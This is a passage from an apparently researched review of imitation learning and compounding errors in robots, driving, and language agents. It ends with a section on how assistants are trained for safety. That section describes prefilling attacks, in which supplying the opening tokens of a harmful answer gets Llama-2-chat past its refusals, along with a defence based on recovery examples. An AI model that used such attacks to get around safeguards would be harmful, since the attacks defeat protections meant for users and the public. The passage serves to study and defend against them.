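Picking the action with the highest average reward is risky because a rarely tried action can look good by luck. One method subtracts a penalty from each action's average, and the penalty shrinks as the action becomes more common in the data. With a penalty of 1/√n for an action that appears n times, an action that averaged 0.8 over 900 tries scores about 0.77, and one that earned 1 on its only try scores 0. The method works on a wide range of datasets, but no single penalty size is best for both nearly expert and very mixed data. It also needs rewards,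 which ordinary demonstrations don't include.

### When random actions make poor training data

*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The model first played by itself, describing the board before each move and predicting the board after it. The researchers replaced these descriptions with the true boards, fine-tuned the model on the records, and then used reinforcement learning. For comparison, they also made fine-tuning records from uniformly random moves.

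| First-stage records | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| Own play, one pass through the data | 29.2% | 52.7% |
| Own play, five passes | 59.8% | 69.5% |
| Random moves, one pass | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Random moves, five passes | 20.2% | 50.0% |

Training on random moves made the model worse than skipping the first stage did. This is good evidence that random play is bad to imitate, but weaker evidence that random play contains too little information about how boxes move. The model was trained on the moves as well as the boards, so it was also learning to move at random. The random records also replaced the model's reasoning with one fixed sentence about pushing the box to the target. Each figure comes from a single run.

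Accurate information about the boards mattered. When Chen and colleagues kept the model's own descriptions, including the mistakes, the success rate on a single attempt fell from 59.8% to 39.2%. They also found that models trained with their method visited fewer states overall than models trained by plain reinforcement learning, but far more of the states on the way to a solution.

Skilled data are especially useful for tasks with several stages, since random movement seldom completes the first. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied six learning algorithms on eight such tasks, with datasets of varying quality. They found that human demonstrations could produce proficient policies on tasks that the reinforcement learning methods of the time could not solve. Weaker demonstrations can also help, since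 π0.7 kept improving as its developers added them with quality labels.

Skilled data can also be better for training a separate predictor. In *Meta Adaptation using Importance Weighted Demonstrations*, Lekkala, Abu-El-Haija and Itti (2019) report better results in a car-racing game when they trained the predictor on a skilled policy's driving instead of random driving. They give no figures, so this is weak evidence.

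### Exploration for tasks nobody has chosen yet

Exploration doesn't have to be random. One method, Plan2Explore, trains several predictors of the next state and rewards an exploring policy for reaching states where they disagree. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, compared it with random exploration in simulated worlds with varied terrain or layouts. They trained each world model without any task, then trained policies for several tasks entirely inside it. The table gives the average score in the worst ten of 100 test environments, when the researchers chose the training environments at random:

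| Task | Plan2Explore | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 749 | 224 |
| Two-legged robot, flipping | 936 | 850 |
| One-legged robot, hopping | 279 | 10 |
| One-legged robot, standing | 662 | 18 |
| Simulated car, sorting blocks | 0.67 | 0.34 |

Random exploration was nearly good enough for flipping, perhaps because a robot that moves at random tumbles a lot, but it was almost useless for hopping and standing on one leg. Collecting more data in the environments where the predictors disagreed most raised Plan2Explore's walking score further, from 749 to 818.

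This is a fair test of two kinds of exploration, and it shows that one exploratory dataset can serve many tasks. It doesn't include a world model trained on expert data, so it can't show how much expert data from one task would have helped with the others.

Rigter and colleagues also bound how much reward a policy loses when it plans with an imperfect model. If each step earns at most 1 and γ discounts later rewards, the loss is at most

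(2γ/(1 − γ)²)(e₁ + e₂),

where e₁ is the average prediction error along the path of the truly best policy, and e₂ is the error along the path of the policy that looks best in the model. The numbers are too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and both errors at 0.01, the bound is 396, although the total reward can't exceed 100.

The two terms are still useful for deciding what data to collect. A good expert's demonstrations can reduce e₁ because they stay close to the best path. Reducing e₂ requires data from the places the planner tends to go, which is probably why SAFER improved when it trained on its own planner's driving. When the task isn't known in advance, collecting data where the model's errors are largest is one way to reduce both terms.

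### Disturbing the expert

Disturbing an expert during a task is often easier than sending a robot to explore. For example, if a device adds small random movements to a driver's steering, the car keeps drifting slightly and the driver keeps correcting it, so the recordings contain many recoveries. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't require the driver to label states that a partly trained model has reached.

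Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, choose the noise to resemble the clone's own mistakes:

1. Record the expert with some initial noise, and train a clone.
2. Compare the clone's actions with the expert's in the recorded states.
3. Set the new noise to have the same pattern as those differences, scaled to the error they expect from the final clone.
4. Record more demonstrations with this noise, retrain on everything, and repeat.

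If the clone is accurate with the pedals but poor at steering, nearly all the noise goes into the steering. The expert then practises recovering from the errors the clone is likely to make.

They justify this with a bound on how much the clone's total error can change when it acts for itself instead of following the expert's recordings. If the error at each of T steps is between 0 and 1, the change is at most T√(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how unlikely the clone's trajectories would be under the process that made the recordings. D is infinite when the expert steers without noise, because such an expert would never produce the clone's slightly different steering angles. Adding noise makes D finite because those angles become possible.

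In simulation, DART performed about as well as DAgger. On a humanoid walker, it needed as little as a third of DAgger's computing time, and the noise reduced the expert's reward during training by only 5%. DAgger's half-trained policies earned 80% less reward than the expert, which could mean many falls on a real robot. In a test with four human demonstrators, where a robot had to push objects aside to grasp a target object, DART improved on behaviour cloning by 62% on average.

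Laskey and colleagues note that noise won't help if the model can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data, which agrees with the theory of the easy regime. They also assume that the noise doesn't change how the demonstrator behaves, but people may well drive differently when noise keeps moving the steering wheel.

### How much noise, and what to record

Zhang and colleagues argue that tuning the noise is unnecessary. In the example with the unknown ξ, the clone couldn't learn which way to correct. A single push of one millimetre is enough to teach it, because the expert corrects by 1.1 millimetres in one direction if ξ = +1 and in the other if ξ = −1.

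Their theorem covers far more complicated systems. It assumes that the environment and the policies are smooth, and that the expert recovers from small disturbances. If half the demonstrations include noise of a suitable fixed size, the clone's total squared error when it acts is at most proportional to T times its error on the recordings. Without the noise, the total error could grow exponentially with T.

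Two details of the method matter. First, the recordings must contain the action the expert intended, not the disturbed action the robot carried out. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, cloning the disturbed actions was catastrophic when the noise was large, while cloning the intended ones improved performance.

Some demonstrations should also be free of noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every demonstration is noisy, in some cases the clone's error never falls below a certain level, however many demonstrations it sees, because the noise has shifted the expert off the path the clone should follow. On HalfCheetah, though, the exact mix of noisy and noise-free demonstrations made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

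With enough noise added equally in every direction, cloning matched DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah. It was more reliable than either on a humanoid robot, because DAgger collected data from poor policies and DART sometimes shaped its noise too aggressively. This weakens the case for DART's extra rounds of data collection, though Zhang and colleagues accept that equal noise may not suit very delicate tasks.

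The theorem does not require the persistent excitation that helps engineers identify a system. A clone's errors enter the environment through its actions, just as the noise does. In directions where noise barely moves the robot, the clone's mistakes also barely move it, so the clone needs little information about those directions. Keeping an imitator on course therefore takes less varied data than learning how the environment works.

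In the drifting-car example, the same recordings can also show how strongly steering affects the car, but only if they include the disturbance as well as the intended action. Training the clone requires only the intended action.

### Committing to several actions

Zhang and colleagues also analyse *action chunking*, which needs no new data. The clone observes the state once, plans several actions, and carries them all out before observing again. This can help because compounding errors often come from a clone reacting badly to its last mistake.

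Suppose a drift x shrinks to 0.8x at each step without steering, but a clone has learned the wrong response, u = 0.4x. If the clone observes the drift at every step, the drift grows by 20% each time. If it instead plans ahead from one observation and wrongly predicts that the drift will halve at every step, it plans the actions 0.4x, 0.2x, 0.1x and so on. The drift is then 1.03 times its original size after three steps, 0.87 times after four and 0.39 times after eight. The clone's response is as wrong as before, but the environment's own damping has time to outweigh it.

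Under suitable conditions, executing long enough chunks of actions provably keeps the clone's total error within a fixed multiple of its error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate. Predicting many actions but executing only the first did not bring the same benefit.

Chunking depends on an environment that damps errors by itself. Robot arms often do, because a low-level controller steers the hand towards each target position. HalfCheetah does not, and chunking performed disastrously there. Chunking makes the clone's lack of training data on off-path states less harmful, but it doesn't teach the clone anything about those states.

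### A few demonstrations and a lot of poorer data

Recordings of mediocre behaviour are often plentiful, but a clone trained on them becomes mediocre too. Chang and colleagues avoid this with a method called MILO, which uses the poorer data only to learn how the environment works. It trains several networks on those data to predict the next state. It then trains a policy inside the learned model to solve

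min over π, max over f of E_π[f(s, a) + b(s, a)] − E_expert[f(s, a)].

Here f is a cost function used to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's, so the policy does best when the two look the same. The penalty b is large where the predictors disagree, which discourages the policy from going where the poorer data provide little information. The practical version also includes an ordinary cloning loss on the expert's examples.

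The theory uses the same concentrability coefficient, applied to the expert's policy. If the poorer data are plentiful enough and cover everything the expert does, the remaining extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². Unlike DAgger, this approach doesn't require an expert who can recover from mistakes. But Foster and colleagues proved that plain cloning can also avoid quadratic growth under favourable conditions, so the theoretical advantage does not always hold.

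Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five simulated robots with a very small number of expert examples and a million steps from a policy that earned 25–66% of the expert's score. They then repeated the test with data from a policy about half as good, or worse, and with random data. A score of 1 equals the expert's:

| Robot | Original poorer data | Weaker data | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
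| Walker | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

Random data gave the worst or joint worst results for every robot, as expected if coverage of the expert's states is what matters. A humanoid that moves at random falls over almost at once, so a million random steps contain very little walking. Some scores vary widely between runs (the 0.21 has a standard deviation of 0.52). The researchers also used the weaker policies' scores as a proxy for coverage instead of measuring it directly.

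MILO beat behaviour cloning on all five robots, including a clone trained on the expert and poorer data together with nothing to separate good actions from bad. But the researchers deliberately made the test hard for cloning by drawing scattered moments from the expert's trajectories, because, they note, a single complete trajectory is often enough for a clone to succeed on these robots. MILO's benefit is clearest when expert examples are very scarce and someone has already recorded reasonably competent behaviour.

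### Searching for a way back

MILO finishes learning before the robot acts. In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) instead have the robot search for a recovery while it acts. Their system, SAILOR, starts with a cloned policy and adds a world model and a reward model that scores how closely the predicted states resemble the expert's.

At each step, the cloned policy proposes its next eight actions. SAILOR tries out 256 small changes to this plan in the world model, and repeats the search around the changes that score best. It then carries out the first action of the improved plan and plans again. If the gripper has just missed a handle, the clone may carry on as though the gripper had caught it, but a plan that goes back for the handle should lead to more expert-like states and score higher.

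The world model trains on a mixture of demonstrations and *on-policy data*, meaning trajectories that the model being trained produces itself. SAILOR uses about a fifth of the practice budget to record the original clone's attempts and the rest to record its own. From time to time, the researchers also train the clone to copy SAILOR's improved actions, so that it needs less correction later. Removing the initial recordings, the mixture of data or this last step made performance worse in the tasks they examined.

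SAILOR succeeded more often than a policy cloned from the same demonstrations in all 12 simulated manipulation tasks, at every number of demonstrations tested. When Jain and colleagues gave the clone five to ten times as many demonstrations, it stopped improving after about 100 and still succeeded less often than SAILOR. Similarly, the clone in the racing game learned nothing new from more laps by the same driver.

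SAILOR could practise in the environment and the clone could not, so the two didn't have equal amounts of experience. A fairer comparison is with a method that also practised but used a learned reward to update its policy directly, without a world model. That method did worse than SAILOR even with five times as much practice. The world model therefore seems to help SAILOR learn from the robot's mistakes, though the experiments don't include a version trained on an equal amount of random data.

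A wider search might have found plans that looked good only because the world model was wrong. Jain and colleagues tested this by searching over eight times as many candidate plans as in training, and success did not fall. One reason may be that the search considers only changes to a sensible plan, in regions where the world model was trained on both the expert's behavior and the robot's own errors.

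### Practising recovery in a learned simulator

Practice in the real world is slow and sometimes dangerous, so some developers have the policy make its mistakes inside a learned world model. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues, 2024) describes a driving policy trained this way at NVIDIA. The training data were 1.2-second clips of expert driving. The policy chose actions and the world model predicted the resulting states, some of which weren't in any recording. Training then adjusted the policy to bring later states back towards those in the expert's clip.

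Popov and colleagues' policy, unlike the world-action models Yu analysed, learns from the predicted consequences of its own actions, so in principle it can learn corrections that are not in any demonstration.

In one town of the CARLA simulator, the new policy completed 80% of routes without a crash, while a clone with the same design completed 30%. In another test, the researchers turned the steering by 30 degrees for 0.3 seconds at a time. In the example they show, the clone hit a guardrail after the second disturbance and the new policy finished the route. They also report that training the clone on ten times as much data did not stop it from drifting.

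The clone lacked both the world model and the random sampling of states during training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. Adding the sampling to the clone helped slightly but did not stop it drifting or crashing, so the world model probably accounts for most of the difference. Popov and colleagues give the crash-free figures for only one town, and they give examples from their disturbance tests but no success rates.

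Practice in a simulator built entirely from expert driving could teach recovery if the recordings contain information about what the steering does. In the drifting-car example they did not, because the expert's steering depended only on the drift. Recordings from real roads contain some, because the roads bend and drivers steer differently from the same position in the lane to follow different routes. A model may be able to apply this information a little way off the usual path. That is much less likely to work for crashes, since Vista and GEM had also learned from ordinary driving and missed most collisions half a second away.

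## Language agents trained on expert task demonstrations

A language agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes a command, receives the response, and writes the next command. A command can be a web search, a click or a line for a computer's terminal. The agent's state is the whole record so far, including the task, its own reasoning and every response.

Developers often train such agents by behaviour cloning, usually with a stronger model as the expert. For a coding agent, they might have the expert attempt thousands of bug fixes, run each project's tests, keep the attempts that pass, and fine-tune a smaller model on them. According to *FailForge* (2026), most training pipelines for coding agents keep verified trajectories and discard failed ones. The loss usually covers only the text the expert wrote, so the model receives the computer's responses as input but isn't trained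 to predict them.

Successful trajectories can still contain an error message and its repair, because experts make small mistakes too. But these trajectories leave out errors that nobody repaired, such as a wrong diagnosis followed by forty useless commands. As in the driving logs, nearly every problem that appears is resolved. If the demonstrations are optimal solutions, even the small mistakes are missing.

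### What pretraining may already supply

Unlike the board-game and street-map networks, which started with no knowledge, a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, including software manuals, error logs and forum posts about programs that wouldn't run. It may therefore have learned what "permission denied" means and what to try next, even if no demonstration contains the phrase. Narrow demonstrations should leave smaller gaps in such a model's knowledge than in that of a small network trained from scratch.

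An agent can't predict from general knowledge alone how a particular website or simulator will respond. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) could not change the weights of their agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they trained a second model to warn it when its next action seemed likely to lead to failure. The warnings raised the agent's success rate from 54.6% to 78.9% in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of a science laboratory, and from 72.7% to 80.4% on the web tasks of WebArena-Lite.

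The warnings removed about half of the failures in ScienceWorld but only about a quarter on the websites, perhaps because pretraining text contains more about websites. The warnings may have supplied strategy as well as facts about the environment, since the second model learned by comparing successful and failed attempts and then from rewards. In a pilot study, a model that predicted only the next response raised success in ScienceWorld to just 58.5%.

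### Early experience

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, train agents on consequences that expert demonstrations leave out, without using rewards. At each state s in the demonstrations, they carry out several actions a′ that the expert did not take and record the state s′ that follows each one.

In *implicit world modelling*, the agent learns to predict the results by minimising

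L = −Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a′).

The same network then trains on the demonstrations by ordinary behaviour cloning. In *self-reflection*, the researchers give the model the results of the expert's action a and of the alternatives, and ask it to write an explanation c of why the expert's choice was better. They then train it to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action:

L = −Σ log p_θ(c, a | s).

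In one example from ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, the task is to put two books on the bed. The agent is at a desk with books on it, and the expert picks one up. If the agent examines a drawer instead, the response is "Nothing happens." The first method trains the model to predict that response. The second trains it to explain that examining the drawer would not help and then to pick up the book.

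For world modelling in ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues randomly chose eight alternatives to the expert's action in every state, which turned 21,031 expert decisions into 189,279 examples. The added examples are exploratory, but only one step away from the expert's path. The model learns only to predict the results of the random moves, whereas in the Sokoban experiment it learned to make them.

Both methods beat plain cloning for all three models on all eight benchmarks. These are some of the success rates for two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters:

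| Test | Model | Cloning | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 3B | 41.8% | 60.2% | 52.7% |
| WebShop | 8B | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 8B | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| WebArena-Lite | 8B | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 8B | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 8B | 63.3% | 78.1% | 72.7% |

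If cloning fails because the demonstrations are narrow, the extra world-modelling data should help most on unfamiliar tasks. That was true of the 8B model in ALFWorld, where world modelling added 14.8 points on unfamiliar tasks and 5.4 on familiar ones. It was not true of the 3B model, which gained 3.1 points on unfamiliar tasks and 5.5 on familiar ones.

The methods also reduced the need for demonstrations. On WebShop, the 8B model trained with early experience and one eighth of the demonstrations, or about 200 human trajectories, did better than the same model trained by cloning all 1,571. In ALFWorld, half the demonstrations were enough to do the same. The advantage remained after later reinforcement learning, when the 3B model on WebShop reached 92.2% if it had started with world modelling and 82.0% if it had started with cloning.

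### Did the observed consequences cause the gain?

Self-reflection also trains the model to reason before it acts, which might help even if the reasoning had nothing to do with real outcomes. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had the model explain the expert's actions without information about any alternatives or their results. They also tried preference training, which makes the expert's action more likely and the alternatives less likely but does not use the outcomes. These are the results for the 8B model:

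| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Explanations without alternatives or outcomes | 25.0% | 74.2% |
| Preference training | 53.1% | 82.8% |
| Self-reflection | 58.2% | 85.2% |
| World modelling | 58.6% | 85.9% |

Explanations alone made the agent worse, so practice at reasoning can't account for the gain. But this comparison removes both the alternative actions and their outcomes. Preference training used the alternative actions without their outcomes and achieved about half of the improvement, although it was unstable and the table reports its best scores before it collapsed. The outcomes probably matter, but part of the benefit may come from contrasting the expert's action with others. A sharper test would pair the same alternative actions with the wrong outcomes.

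Other differences could also have contributed:

- **Access to the environment.** Zhang and colleagues could try actions in the environment, while the clone had only the demonstrations.
- **Amount of training.** They report giving every method the same number of updates. But one pass through the ALFWorld world-modelling data involves 4.5 times as many examples as two passes through the demonstrations, which is hard to reconcile with equal budgets.
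- **Data quality.** For self-reflection on WebShop, they used only trajectories from tasks that could be finished in fewer than 15 steps, so this method also had cleaner examples.

*ECHO* (2026) better isolates the effect of next-state prediction by comparing agents trained by the same reinforcement learning method, with and without an extra loss for predicting the terminal's output. The extra loss improved all three starting models on every benchmark and made them much better at predicting the terminal's responses. This is good evidence that learning to predict consequences can itself improve an agent, at least when it is also learning from rewards.

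### On-policy expert corrections

Early experience covers only one step off the expert's path, but a coding agent can stay off it for much longer. In one example from *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025), an agent spent its first 29 turns failing to find a bug.

They also measured how far such agents drift from the expert they were trained to copy. They ran each model 50 times on ten bugs, converted the history at every turn into a list of numbers with a text-embedding model, and compared the resulting distributions. After a brief dip, the distance between student and expert rose sharply from about turn 10 to turn 30 and then kept growing. The distance between samples of the expert's runs stayed low. This shows that the student reaches different histories than the expert does, though some of the differences may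 reflect another approach or writing style rather than a mistake.

DAgger would ask the expert for one action in each state the student reaches. Lauffer, in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, explains that this is awkward for language agents. A single corrective action doesn't produce a finished attempt that unit tests can check, and switching to the expert at every turn means reprocessing a long history each time. The alternative works like this:

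1. The student starts on a bug.
2. At a turn chosen at random between 0 and 30, the expert takes over. It receives the student's history as if it were its own and finishes the task.
3. The researchers keep the trajectory only if the fix passes every test, and discard it if it contains long runs of repeated actions or file-reading.
4. They train the student on the expert's turns, with the student's turns as context only.

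Their larger student was a 32-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 2,000 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the expert. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems:

| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |
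| As above, also imitating the student's turns | 31.8% |
| As above, without the repetition filter | 36.4% |

The second and fourth rows use almost the same number of trajectories, so the corrections seem to have helped more than the demonstrations they replaced. The difference is only 20 problems, and some of it could be luck, but the smaller mixture also did better than the 3,000 demonstrations. A 7-billion-parameter student improved too, from 13.3% to 17% on a different set of problems.

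Training on the student's turns removed nearly all of the benefit for the larger model, much as the grid-world models had copied the novice's moves into penalized cells. Trajectories the student produced from start to finish also made the larger model worse, even when they passed every test. Some bugs were easy enough for the student to fix even while repeating steps pointlessly, so filtering by success alone left trajectories with bad habits in the training data.

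### Does fine-tuning only memorise?

Reinforcement learning also trains an agent in the states it reaches itself. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on two tasks. In a card game, an 11-billion-parameter model had to combine four cards to make 24. Face cards all counted as 10 in training, but the test prompt gave them values of 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions and then had to answer with "left" and "right". Both kinds of training started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation.

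| Test with changed rules | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

(The card figures are games won, and the navigation figures are correct steps.)

Fine-tuning made the model worse in every case, and reinforcement learning made it better. But reinforcement learning failed completely on the card game when the model had not been fine-tuned first, and it could not restore the performance of a model that had been fine-tuned too much. Reinforcement learning also used richer data, because after a wrong answer the model received feedback and tried again with its earlier attempts still in the input. Under the changed card rules, reinforcement learning improved performance by only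 0.48 points when the model had one attempt per game, compared with 5.99 when it had ten. Some of the advantage of reinforcement learning may therefore come from practice at correcting mistakes.

A navigation score of 1.3% is much worse than guessing among a few directions, which suggests that the model was answering in the wrong vocabulary. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found this problem in Sokoban, in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with moves always named up, down, left and right, then tested it with a prompt that renamed them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its success rate fell from 98% to zero. With the same new prompt, but with answers scored by the old names, the success rate was 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles but ignored the instructions for naming moves, which had never varied in training.

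This is a gap in coverage, and Lin and colleagues closed it by using random words for the moves in each training example. They also tried adding written reasoning to the demonstrations:

| Training | Original puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger puzzles, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Varied instructions | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| Written reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
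| Both | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Training on varied instructions taught the model to follow new instructions but didn't help with harder puzzles, where training on written reasoning was more useful. The result is strong evidence against the claim that fine-tuning only leads to memorisation, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning is as good as reinforcement learning. The comparison includes no reinforcement learning run with varied instructions, and the written reasoning came from a model that had itself been trained on the task by reinforcement learning.

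Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on matched amounts of data. They trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on twelve other kinds of task. Reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem, while the usual fine-tuning dataset contains one correct solution for each. When they gave fine-tuning as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, its results on the other tasks were only slightly worse. Fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning when they added about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, which made up roughly 70% of the enlarged dataset.

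They attribute the improvement to rare solution methods, which larger datasets are more likely to include. Wrong attempts may also contain many correct steps. But the scores partly reflect answer format. After fine-tuning on one solution per problem from a larger model, their model scored 1.1% on a test with up to ten choices per question, where random guessing would score at least 10%. Their best dataset beat reinforcement learning, but 90% of its solutions came from the model that reinforcement learning had produced. In this experiment, fine-tuning could pass on the results of exploration but did not replace the exploration itself.

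Other recent results support Chu and colleagues. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), where models learned to predict their own behaviour, all three methods that included fine-tuning made the model worse across a set of other tasks, while all three that used only reinforcement learning improved it. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) found that fine-tuned agents often called the wrong tool when the tools' names changed, and more so with further training. Agents trained by reinforcement learning made fewer such errors, though they also became less robust over time.

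The slogan therefore describes what often happens with standard datasets, not a fixed limit of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning produces varied attempts by default, while people building a demonstration dataset have to add the variety themselves. Even reinforcement learning benefits from added variety. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents generalised substantially better when trained in several environments.

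### Failed trajectories as training data

Failed attempts are a plentiful source of variety. Ding (2026) notes in *AgentHER* that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, succeeds on only 14–20% of WebArena tasks, so keeping only successes would discard most of its attempts. Ding's method finds something that a failed attempt did achieve and rewrites the instructions to make that the goal, much as the planning experiments turned the end of a random walk into its goal. Adding the relabelled attempts improved results by 7.6–11.4% over fine-tuning on successes alone.

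Models can also learn from failures without relabelling. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen model on terminal sessions:

| Training data | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| 8,100 successes by Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| 8,100 successes by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.5% | 20.6% |
| 2,500 failures by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 16.1% |

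Training the larger model on one expert's failures helped about as much as training it on three times as many successes from another expert. The paper suggests that the model learned how the expert inspected files and checked its work, which was useful even though the final result was wrong. But the same expert's successes helped more, and the smaller model learned little from failures. Because the sets differ in size, the table doesn't show whether a failure is less useful than a success from the same expert.

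A more direct approach is to train agents to repair their own failures. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a 9-billion-parameter model attempt terminal tasks and saved the computer's exact state after each failure. A stronger model continued from that state, told only that the attempt had failed. The researchers then fine-tuned the first model on the successful repairs. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the agent attempted tasks from the beginning and also repeatedly tried to recover from its own latest failures.

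On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the original model solved 20.2% of tasks, and fine-tuning on repairs raised this to 25.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning then reached 28.0%, and reinforcement learning with recovery practice reached 34.8%. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the difference between the two reinforcement learning methods is six tasks. The final agent recovered more often from all five types of error examined, but it still recovered from four of them at most 32% of the time.

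*FC-SWE* (2026) tests whether a coding agent benefits from seeing its failed attempt during training or whether a second try is enough. Two agents had second attempts during training, but only one was shown its failed fix and the test results. When both received this feedback after training, the agent trained with it fixed 19.0% of the bugs it had initially failed to fix, and the other fixed 12.6%. Their success rates on first attempts were much closer, at 41.7% and 40.4%. Training with feedback on failures therefore seems to have mainly improved the agent's ability to recover from them.

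Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches some recovery too. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a model before and after such training on the same 191 histories, each ending in a failed tool call. The model corrected the call 27.2% of the time before training and 41.4% after.

Some developers already build corrections into their training data. *Motif 3* (2026), a language model's technical report, describes how the developers found the decisions that tend to go wrong in unsuccessful runs, created related examples, and trained on corrected continuations.

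Adding failures labeled only by outcome is less reliable. *LEAF* (2026) fine-tuned robot policies on successful and failed runs marked with their outcomes, then asked for success at test time. This did not improve recovery when the total amount of training was held fixed. The failures took the place of successful examples, but the experiment doesn't show whether that explains the result. More detailed labels worked better for π0.7.

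Agents also do better if they avoid errors in the first place. In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), inserting failed commands and their error messages into an agent's history reduced its success rate by 1.9–3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral text of the same length. This may be because a model trained to continue text predicts more mistakes after a history full of them, just as the chess network seemed to imitate weak players. Rewarding agents for issuing fewer failed commands, as well as for finishing the task, raised one model's success rate in ALFWorld from 31.2% to 41.2%.

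## Assistants trained on curated examples of good conduct

To turn a language model into an assistant, developers train it on polite, honest replies, including refusals of dangerous requests. They often also remove abusive text from the material used for *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training. Like a model trained to imitate a careful driver, the assistant then has few examples of things going wrong.

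How much of the evidence from driving and games applies to assistants depends on what counts as the environment. The state is the conversation so far, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages and what the assistant has already written in its current reply. The action is the next token (a word or part of a word), which is added to the text. The uncertain part is how the user will respond. The experiments on assistants discussed here don't measure how well a model predicts users' reactions, so only the analogy with driving and games supports the idea that training on curated conduct leaves a model ignorant of them. Researchers can measure how the assistant's own earlier words affect what it writes next by writing the start of a reply themselves and seeing how the model continues.

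### Replies that are good from the first word

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) ran this test on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama-2 in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Given 330 harmful requests, the model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue, a method known as a *prefilling attack*. The model gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time with five tokens supplied and 57.0% of the time with 40.

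This is a measured failure in an off-path state. The probability of a harmful reply h to a request x is a product,

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁),

where h₁ is the first token. Training can make the product tiny by reducing only the first factor. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests but always finishes what it starts. An ordinary test would find a failure rate of 0.1%, while an attacker who supplies the opening would succeed every time. When Qi and colleagues compared chat models with the versions that had no safety training, the predictions on harmful answers differed mainly in the first few tokens.

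They trace this to the training data. People who write demonstrations have no reason to write a reply that starts helping with a dangerous request and then refuses. Reinforcement learning rarely supplies such examples either, because it trains on the model's own replies, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never starts by helping. DAgger could miss these harmful openings too, because an attacker creates them and the model rarely produces them by mistake.

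Qi and colleagues' remedy is to write *recovery examples*. Each contains a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal r. The loss is

−log p_θ(r | x, h₁, …, h_k).

The value of k is zero in half the cases and a random number from 1 to 100 in the rest. As in the training of coding agents on expert corrections, the bad start is only context, so the model does not learn to write it. The training data combined 256 such examples with ordinary requests and the model's original answers to them.

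| Attack on the same harmful requests | Original model | After recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
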